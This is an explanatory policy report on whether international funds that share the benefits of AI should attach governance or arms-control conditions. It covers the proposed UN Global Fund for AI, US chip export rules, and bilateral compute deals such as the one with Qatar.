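# Should international funds that share the benefits of advanced AI carry governance or arms-control conditions?

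## What is an AI benefit-sharing fund, and what can be made conditional?

An AI benefit-sharing fund is a pool of money from governments, companies or foundations that helps countries gain benefits from artificial intelligence (AI) that the market would not bring them. The most similar funds are in global health, where Gavi subsidises vaccines for poorer countries and the Global Fund pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The idea is new in AI. A proposal for a voluntary Global Fund for AI has been before the United Nations since 2024, and researchers have outlined several others.

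The transfers are called benefit sharing, whoever pays for them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use the term for efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social gains. The effort has to be deliberate, so a farmer in Kenya who gains something by using a free chatbot is not an example of benefit sharing. Many small schemes already meet the definition, such as training centres, research grants and open datasets, but Dennis and colleagues found none large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme.

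### What a fund could share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by where they fall in the making of AI: the inputs, the finished systems, or the profits.

The main input is compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or time on them. States could build a shared pool of it, much as European governments pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud services for developers in poorer countries. Another input is skilled people, and a fund could pay for university partnerships or for jobs that keep engineers at home. A third is data. Aya, a project by the company Cohere, collected text in dozens of languages that most training sets neglect. Knowledge of how to train a model is also an input, though companies guard the most valuable parts of it.

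Countries that receive finished AI systems don't have to pay to develop them. Their programmers can use a model through an API, which sends requests to a model running on the provider's machines. They can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its numerical parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Price is an obstacle to using paid services. In January 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

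Benefits can also be shared as money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above some very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or a group of them could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The advantage of cash is that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, which may have nothing to do with AI.

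A fund could pay for any of this, but it would probably have to pay for several things at once, because chips are of little use to a country without engineers or steady electricity. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access.

### Why anyone would share

Dennis and colleagues find three families of motive behind the calls for benefit sharing, and each implies a different attitude to conditions.

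Development is the most familiar reason for such a fund. AI may raise productivity and improve health care or farming, but rich countries are better placed to use it early, and automation could erode the advantage that many poorer countries have in labour-intensive work. Someone who supports a fund for this reason will judge a condition mainly by whether it makes the help more useful to the people it is for.

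Other advocates care more about technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues define as a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. These advocates fear that a few states will use their control of AI to extract concessions, as others have done with oil. On this view, conditions can defeat the purpose of the transfer. If the provider forbids the recipient to develop competing models, or requires it to use only the provider's cloud, the recipient may become less able to build its own technology.

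The last family is geopolitical. A leading AI state might share benefits to win partners and markets, or to spread tools for cyber defence and detecting epidemics, which also protect the giver. It might require recipients to join a safety agreement. It might also hope to calm a race, since a country that expects a share of the benefits loses less by coming second. That effect is uncertain, because in some models of AI competition, sharing the technology itself narrows the gap and leads a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. States with these geopolitical motives often make the offer in order to secure the condition, and most proposals for governance and arms-control conditions come from this reasoning.

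### Who holds the compute

A provider can only set terms for something that others cannot easily get elsewhere, and compute fits that description better than anything else on the list. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share is also growing, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to the same report, but many are weaker models, so its share of computing power is lower.

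Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A fund that wanted to hand out computing time on a large scale would therefore probably have to buy it from a few American companies or persuade them to donate it.

These figures describe where the chips are and who owns them, not who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes many systems that customers can use remotely through the cloud. A ministry in Accra can run its work on machines in Virginia, but only as long as the company that owns them and the government that regulates that company allow it.

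### Kinds of condition

Conditionality means making a benefit depend on something the recipient does, promises or refrains from doing. Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza (2023) observe in *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality* that official development aid always comes with some conditions, and that these have shifted over time from promoting the recipient's growth towards serving interests that donors share with the recipient or hold on their own account. Since some conditions are unavoidable, the question for an AI fund is how far they should reach.

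To tell them apart, suppose a benefit-sharing fund runs a computing cluster for its members, and a country's health ministry applies for a year's use of it to train a model that reads chest X-rays.

The fund could require the ministry to use its hours on the X-ray model, account for them, and publish the model's accuracy. These are programme conditions, which cover only the use of the benefit and the results of the project. A governance condition covers the country's wider AI policy. For example, the fund might ask for a law that requires every AI developer in the country to report serious accidents, including developers who will never use the cluster. An arms-control condition goes further and requires the country to limit, give up or open to inspection some dangerous or military activity. The government might have to let inspectors into a defence ministry data centre, or promise never to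 build models that help design pathogens.

A condition can have a security purpose and still be only a programme condition. Suppose the fund bans the use of its cluster for developing cyberweapons. The ban binds the country only while it is using the fund's machines, so the country could comply fully and still develop the weapons on its own chips. It might even find this easier than before, because moving its X-ray work to the fund's cluster would free up those chips. A fund that wants to influence what a country does beyond its use of the fund's property needs one of the wider conditions.

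A fund must also choose when a condition applies. The two main options are an entry condition, which a country must meet before it receives any benefits, and a continuing condition, which it must keep meeting to receive more. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot meet their payments abroad, has long used both. It can demand "prior actions", steps that a government takes before the IMF approves the loan or completes a review. It also sets targets for the life of the programme, pays most loans in instalments, and reviews progress. If a government misses a binding numerical target, the IMF's board can grant a waiver, for instance because the slip was small or the government is already correcting it. For the cluster, an entry condition would require the country to pass its accident-reporting law before the ministry first logs in. Under a continuing condition,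 the fund would release the hours each quarter as long as the reports keep coming.

The IMF's guidelines on conditionality also distinguish between conditions that a country meets by reaching a result and conditions that it meets by taking or refraining from an action. Arms-control conditions mostly require a country to refrain from an action. It is harder for a fund to confirm that nobody in a country is training a forbidden model than to confirm that the country has passed a law.

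Last, a provider can offer something new or threaten to take something away. Oxford Analytica's *Conditionality continues despite reform*, a briefing on development aid, describes aid as a carrot and its withdrawal as a possible stick. The fund could offer the health ministry a second year on the cluster if the government signs a safety agreement, or threaten to cut the first year short if it refuses.

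Whether a country sees a conditional offer as a reward or a threat depends on what it would otherwise have had. Dennis and colleagues describe a leading state that puts new controls on technology that was spreading through ordinary trade, then offers to relax them in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. The offer is formally a reward, but a ministry that could have rented the same computing time commercially a year earlier will see it as much more like a threat.

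### Benefits that a provider can take back

Unlike most gifts, cloud computing stays under the provider's control. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. If a government breaks its promise in the seventh month, the fund can close its health ministry's account in the eighth. Access to a model through an API works the same way. The provider has leverage for as long as the recipient needs the service, so revocable benefits suit conditions that the recipient must keep meeting.

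A provider cannot take back cash that a country has spent or open model weights that people have copied. Dennis and colleagues warn that some modes of access make it practically impossible to restrict or recall a capability after it has spread, even if a safety problem emerges. Delivered chips are nearly as hard to recover without the recipient's help. Engineers might one day build controls into the hardware, but Dennis and colleagues think this still needs a great deal of research. For benefits of this kind, the provider has the most leverage just before delivery, when it can insist on entry conditions. Afterwards it can refuse further help, complain, or apply pressure in some unrelated way.

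The design of a transfer can make a benefit easier or harder to take back. If money is paid in instalments, the provider can withhold whatever it has not yet paid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions, sets out two ways for states that have jointly trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to distribute it. Users could reach the model directly through an API, or a licensed body in each participating state could receive a copy and run its own service. A local copy may be faster and more efficient, but it is much harder to take back than API access.

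Even cloud access is only partly revocable. Once the ministry has trained its X-ray model and downloaded the weights, closing its account doesn't affect the model. This hardly matters for X-rays, but if someone uses the cluster to train something dangerous, the fund has to notice before the training ends.

Whatever gives the provider leverage over the recipient also gives the recipient a reason for caution. If a government builds public services on someone else's cloud, the provider can later use that dependence to press it on other matters. Dennis and colleagues consider the case where a leading state breaks its commitments and leaves the recipient more exposed than if the help had never come. A sensible government might accept a smaller benefit that nobody can switch off, or find a second supplier. Having a second supplier would also reduce the first provider's leverage. Guillaumont and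 colleagues note that traditional aid donors can demand less when recipients have others to turn to. Bargaining theorists use the term "outside option" for what a state can get if it refuses an offer.

Supporters of governance and arms-control conditions argue that the promise of AI's benefits could persuade states to accept safety rules they would otherwise ignore, and that sharing without such rules could spread dangerous capabilities. Opponents reply that the few countries with the compute would write the terms, which would deepen other countries' dependence and concentrate power further. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) already fear that benefit sharing itself could have both effects.

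## What is the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, and has it been approved?

The Global Fund for AI is a proposed voluntary UN fund that would pay for basic AI capacity in the countries that have the least of it. As of early December 2026, it has not been approved. The General Assembly asked for financing options and received a report on them, but does not appear to have acted on it. No government or company appears to have publicly pledged any money.

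The plan is still useful for thinking about conditions, because the report describes in some detail how a UN fund might choose and pay recipients. Payments could depend on the results of the funded projects, and recipients would be expected to write a national AI strategy, but the plan includes no arms-control conditions.

### From a recommendation to a target

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had convened, proposed the fund in its final report in September 2024. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". According to a summary by GZERO Media, the fund would collect donations from public and private groups and spend them in countries with fewer resources. In published remarks, Guterres listed it alongside a scientific panel on AI, a global dialogue on AI governance and a network for building AI skills.

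In the same month, the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In paragraph 63, which mentions the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take the Advisory Body's recommendations into account. They agreed to consider options but did not agree to create a fund. The UN's *Objective 5.9*, a web page that tracks this request, lists one milestone, the delivery of a report, and marks it as completed.

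Guterres delivered the options in a July 2025 report (UN, 2025, document A/79/966). That September, he said he would soon consult governments and possible funders about setting up the fund (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). The $3 billion figure comes from his February 2026 speech in New Delhi (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*), in which he said the sum was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

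In August 2025 the Assembly created two of the Advisory Body's other proposals, the scientific panel and the global dialogue, in a single resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It has passed no such resolution for the fund. When the dialogue first met in July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, told reporters that the fund would not be set up before September and would carry over into the Assembly's next annual session. Donmez (2026), reporting for the Anadolu news agency, adds that Baerbock thought it too early to discuss figures, although Guterres had named one five months earlier.

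Eleven days later, Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Berker, 2026). In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres "has called for". His recommendations do not seem to have been published by early December.

The latest occasion for an announcement was an AI safety summit that Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres told the summit that he had proposed a fund, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also suggested that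 neighbouring countries share regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The Call to Action is a political appeal with no firm financial commitments. It seeks about $3 billion in initial pledges but names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the money. The Assembly's current session runs until September 2027, which leaves time for a vote.

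### What approval would mean

A voluntary trust fund is the easiest kind of international fund to create. The UN's financial regulations let the Secretary-General set up trust funds and accept voluntary contributions, although contributions that would create extra costs for the organisation need the General Assembly's consent. In principle, Guterres could therefore open a small fund without a vote. A resolution would give the fund more authority and might reassure donors, but it would not oblige them to pay.

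A treaty-based fund takes much longer to set up than a trust fund. Governments have to negotiate the treaty, sign it and then ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, and it binds only the states that ratify it. But a treaty can require its richer members to contribute and all its members to follow rules, including rules about inspection. A trust fund can only write conditions into its grant agreements, and if a recipient breaks them, the fund can do little except stop paying and perhaps ask for its money back.

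This difference matters for arms control because a promise to keep inspectors in a country's data centres for twenty years would fit badly into a three-year grant.

Under either route, governments also need permission to spend, which in the United States means an act of Congress. A spending law of February 2026 gave $1.25 billion to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, according to The Standard's *HIV funding squeeze deepens as US commits $887m to DRC Ebola response*. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI, and it could attach conditions to the money. The fund's largest donors could therefore add governance conditions that the UN's own documents don't contain.

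Even that well-known health fund recently missed its target, raising $12.64 billion of $18 billion, or about 70%, according to UA.News' *Dr. Mark Dybul to lead the Global Fund from 2027*. An AI fund would ask the same treasuries for money without two decades of results to show them. Foundations and companies might well contribute first, because they don't need a legislature's permission.

### How the fund would work

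The UN report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. In tier 0, which it calls "AI nascent", electricity and internet connections are unreliable, few people in government or business have any expertise, and most governments have no AI strategy. Countries in tier 1 have some computing hardware in universities or public institutions and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 2 countries have national data centres or mid-sized clusters and a growing private sector. In tier 3, businesses and public services use AI widely. Tier 4 countries are the leaders and train their own large models.

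The fund would mainly serve countries in tier 0, and those in tier 1 where appropriate. Investors and development banks already have some reason to invest in countries in higher tiers, but the expected returns in the lowest tiers are too small to attract them. Most recipients would be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states.

Each of these countries should end up with what the report calls a "minimum irreducible capacity", meaning a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national AI strategy and some international collaboration. In practice, a country might have a small amount of local hardware, rent the rest from cloud providers, and adapt existing models. A national AI centre would manage the shared equipment and run the training. The report says the package would be similar in size everywhere, but it doesn't say how many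 chips or engineers that means. Someone would have to settle those numbers before the fund could check whether a country had reached the minimum.

An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Guterres's later target of $3 billion is the top of that range. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable by its development categories. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million, though a smaller group would get more per country. That amount could pay for a useful national centre, but it would not bring a country anywhere near frontier AI. It may also be too little to persuade a government to give up something it considers important for its security.

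All contributions would be voluntary, and most would come from governments and foundations. The report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate. As a precedent, the report cites an airline ticket charge for Unitaid, a global health initiative. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion, but that took nearly two decades. Other suggestions are small donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, joint financing with development banks, and bonds that would let the fund spend future pledges early.

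A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested groups, including representatives of the recipients, would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposed investments, and a separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. The report recommends making contributions and decisions public, and suggests that the fund close once it has met its goals. It does not specify how the committee would divide its votes, and a committee in which donors hold most of them could add conditions that a more balanced one would reject.

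In 2025, African governments and their partners also resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, twenty times the UN's target. The report warns that many such announcements do not identify a source of funding, and that even if the African fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from recent schemes. The UN fund might be the only offer those states get, so they would have little to fall back on if they rejected its terms.

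### Which conditions the plan contains

Most of them are programme conditions. One of the report's options, borrowed from the health Global Fund, is performance-based grants. Payments under these grants depend on reaching agreed outcomes. A country might receive one instalment to open its AI centre and another when the centre has trained a certain number of engineers. If it missed the target, it would lose funding.

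Tying payments to targets is a problem for the poorest countries. A government with unreliable electricity and few engineers is more likely to miss a target for reasons it can't control, and it has no other money to keep the project going. The report partly accounts for this by also recommending ordinary grants, paid based on a plan and a budget, on the grounds that tier 0 countries need predictable funding.

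Under conditional debt forgiveness, a creditor cancels some of what a country owes, and the country spends an equivalent amount on AI infrastructure, skills and institutions. A government relieved of a $40 million debt, for example, would have to spend $40 million on AI, even if it would rather build clinics. The report suggests milestones to check that the spending happens, such as a minimum amount of computing infrastructure or a national strategy by a certain date. These are still conditions on a programme, though they can commit a larger share of a poor country's budget than conditions on a grant would.

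The national strategy is closer to a governance condition. In 2024, 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. The report's idea of a strategy covers regulation, data, human rights and ethics, so a fund that pays for one affects more than its own projects. However, the report leaves the content to each government and treats the strategy mainly as something the fund would help a country produce, not as an entry condition.

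The report cites a German training programme for officials as evidence that help alone can work. Over 87% of its graduates reportedly implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. This is weak evidence, because governments that send officials on such a course were probably already planning a strategy, and a single official rarely implements one.

Under the plan, recipients would also be expected to take part in international work on AI norms, including human rights law. The Advisory Body had hoped that shared funding would promote "habits of cooperation" and compatible rules. The report says that computing time or training donated by companies or governments should fit the recipient's strategy and "shared normative commitments", but it doesn't list those commitments. Supporters of governance conditions could later cite that phrase, though recipients could object that it is vague.

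The report doesn't require recipients to adopt a particular safety standard or report serious accidents. It also doesn't call for inspections, limits on military AI or measures to prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading.

One reason may be that the intended recipients have little to disarm. At Bridgetown, Guterres said the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Neither country is in tier 0. An arms-control condition on this fund would bind the states furthest from the frontier but not the ones whose military AI worries other countries.

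The argument is weaker for capabilities that are cheap to use. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that AI-assisted targeting and similar tools are within reach of armed groups as well as states, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Someone in a country too poor to train a frontier model could still misuse one that others have trained. Conditions on access and security would address that risk more directly than a promise to forgo a military programme the country doesn't have.

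### A civilian process

The fund grew out of the UN's main work on AI governance, which the UN has kept separate from its work on weapons. At the July dialogue, Guterres said the discussion was about civilian AI but that AI "does not respect that line", Donmez reported. The Bridgetown summit also left out military AI, according to Berliner Zeitung.

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, also handles military AI. In 2024 it approved a text on the subject by 165 votes to 2, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The text called on states to help developing countries with responsible military AI by voluntarily exchanging good practices and lessons learned. A UN document has therefore already addressed assistance and military AI together, but it did not offer assistance in exchange for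 restraint.

Agreement on that track has since become harder. The United States supported a text of this kind in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation said the 2025 text risked leading to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have been extended until 2028, Berliner Zeitung reported.

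Attaching military conditions to the fund would therefore require widening the mandate of a process that states have deliberately kept civilian, and some of the process's supporters would probably leave. Requiring recipients to use the fund's equipment only for civilian purposes would be much easier. That is a programme condition that follows from the mandate, though it wouldn't cover a country's other computers.

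The civilian limit also allows some security conditions. Requiring recipients to keep a powerful model from people who want to engineer a pathogen, or to report serious AI accidents, is a matter of public safety, whether or not an army is involved. Member states could add such terms without reopening the question of military AI, if enough of them wanted to.

### How states divide over the UN's role

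In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions on 25 November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release. Russian reports date the vote to 24 November and count 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

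The committee was not voting on the Global Fund for AI. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that the draft's title refers to support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. The draft also calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states, and explicitly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it with Russia.

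Many of the 57 governments that voted against the Russian draft objected to how it was made. EconoTimes reports that Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Some of the opposition may also have been to Russia as the sponsor. The vote should not be read as opposition to all UN involvement, because in February 2026 the Assembly had approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with European countries in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against (AP, 2026).

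The United States has a more fundamental objection, which is to the UN governing AI at all. At the February vote, the US delegate said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and promised to work with "like-minded nations" instead, according to AP. In September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States cannot veto a voluntary fund, but most of the world's AI compute is in the country and belongs to its companies, so a fund that Washington actively opposed would have trouble obtaining what it wanted to share. American officials who reject UN rules for their own country might still want a fund to impose rules on others, though they would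 probably prefer to set those terms in their own agreements.

China has taken the opposite position on the UN. It voted for the Russian draft, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China has also called for limits on AI for safety, but it has not said that poorer countries should have to accept such limits to receive help. It has been promoting its own AI cooperation organisation.

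European governments want both a UN role and stronger safety rules. When the Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025, Denmark, speaking for the EU, said both would help developing countries build capacity, according to the UN's record of the meeting. President Emmanuel Macron of France went further in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, dpa-AFX reported. He argued that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. That is a governance condition, but it depends on Europe's value as a market and would work without any fund.

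Finland and Norway have called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards for frontier AI and enable verification. Kenya and South Africa are among the states that endorsed the call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The call also asks governments to ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, but it does not make this help and oversight conditional on each other. Norway nevertheless voted against the Russian draft.

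Developing countries do not vote as a bloc on these matters, but they agree that they want more resources and more say. In 2025 Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, stressed sovereignty, fairness and "robust capacity-building", according to the UN. In the November vote, Brazil, India and Mexico supported the Russian draft, though Mexico asked other states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next global dialogue, according to EconoTimes. Funding their participation would cost far less than a $3 billion fund.

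The position that Barbadian leader Mottley took in Bridgetown shows that a government can object to dependence and still want strict conditions, in this case ones that the recipient sets for the supplier. Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua. Berliner Zeitung reported that she also wanted an AI company to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and a purchase contract that lets the government shut off whatever it has bought.

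## What conditions do governments already attach to AI access?

Countries that want advanced AI chips or models already have to accept conditions, and governments set nearly all of them through export licences and bilateral deals. The United States has the most to offer and sets the most conditions, mainly to keep Chinese companies from using its chips. China mostly offers training and membership in a new organisation, with few visible obligations. France has proposed a condition about the safety of AI itself, but it would bind the companies that supply AI, not the countries that receive it.

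Most of these arrangements are sales rather than benefit sharing. They still matter because a fund that bought American chips for poorer countries would need the US government's permission, like any other buyer.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion rule, which would have given most countries a quota of American AI chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), buyers in 18 close allies would have faced no limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would still have got almost nothing. Every other country could have bought about 50,000 advanced chips. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips would have needed no licence and would not have counted towards the quota, which would mainly have helped universities,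 hospitals and research organisations.

A country could exceed its quota if its companies or its government accepted further conditions. A company that met American security standards could apply to become a "national validated end user" and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, on top of the national quota. The standards covered ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. These were programme conditions, which applied to the data centre that received the chips and were meant to stop anyone from stealing the models stored there or diverting the chips to a prohibited user.

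Governments could double their country's quota to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement that aligned their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with US policies. This was a governance condition because it could have changed how a country traded with other countries, including China. The White House said the arrangements would encourage shared values in AI, but the three subjects it listed did not include testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents.

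Some limits applied regardless of what a country promised. Large cloud companies with a worldwide authorisation had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models.

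The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the main reasons were that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Some of those countries were military allies, and *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, had predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent their treatment. The rule was never enforced, so it doesn't show whether a larger quota would have persuaded governments to change their export controls.

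On the day it dropped the rule, BIS also warned companies about advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models. Companies that use these chips risk violating American export controls, with penalties that can include fines and imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A company that had never bought anything from the United States could therefore still face an American restriction on buying from China.

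### The export rule in force

A Chinese company that cannot import the best American chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, mainly concerns this kind of remote access. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts serving such customers on that scale.

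The new threshold is less than half the size of the orders that the Diffusion rule exempted, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Those orders could contain about 1,700 chips, so the new threshold is equivalent to fewer than 850 of the same chips. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

Data centres have to show who their customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use, so the exporter has a strong reason not to ship. The checks extend to customers' own customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter would need a licence if it had reason to know that, for example, a Thai company would rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese firm.

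Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The requirement does not apply if the recipient is an American company and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved companies.

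Most of these duties fall on companies, but BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond by restricting imports, requiring new licences or lowering the country's status in the American export system. In practice, this is a governance condition. Malaysia has signed no agreement to police the customers of its data centres, but a Malaysian minister who wants local companies to keep receiving American chips has a reason to do so.

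The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS previously told cloud providers it did not regulate the sale of computing time, and that BIS supported a bill to give it that power. Congress has not passed the bill, so companies could argue in court that BIS has exceeded its authority.

For many other countries, the terms are now looser than the Diffusion rule would have made them. The November rule formally ended the national quotas, the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. Even China can buy some American AI chips. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must certify that their customers have adequate security and that the sales will not leave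 American buyers short, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026).

### Deals with Gulf states

Wealthy governments can negotiate directly with Washington. On 23 November 2026, the United States agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. In return, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists security requirements for physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities. BIS will monitor compliance. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

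The Commerce Department's announced conditions cover security against diversion, but not the safety of AI models or Qatar's military use of AI. The deal runs for about two years, so Washington keeps some leverage through its power to refuse licenses for later shipments. American companies will also run most of the hardware.

Other Gulf states reportedly accepted an investment condition unrelated to safety or diversion. Licences for Nvidia and Cerebras chips required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Tom's Hardware's later article *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports the same term for Saudi Arabia. An oil exporter can afford the matching investment, but it would double the cost of a small data centre for a country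 that needs a grant to build one.

In early 2026, the Commerce Department considered applying this approach more widely. A draft rule would have required foreign companies to invest in American infrastructure before building clusters of 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their activities and accept on-site inspections by American officials. The department withdrew the draft in March. If it had become law, American officials might have inspected data centres in dozens of countries, but to enforce the terms of a sale rather than to limit weapons.

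### The American AI Exports programme

Most American export policy restricts sales, but the government also promotes them. The American AI Exports Program, now officially the American SI Exports Program, carries out a presidential order to spread American AI abroad. Groups of companies assemble full packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, which American diplomats offer to foreign buyers. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. Selected packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering a full package.

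The American AI Exports Program's conditions for joining apply to sellers. Companies based in China or under Chinese control can't take part, and an export package normally meets the American-content test if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Officials also consider cybersecurity and how buyers will use the package. The published criteria do not require the buyer's government to adopt any AI safety rules.

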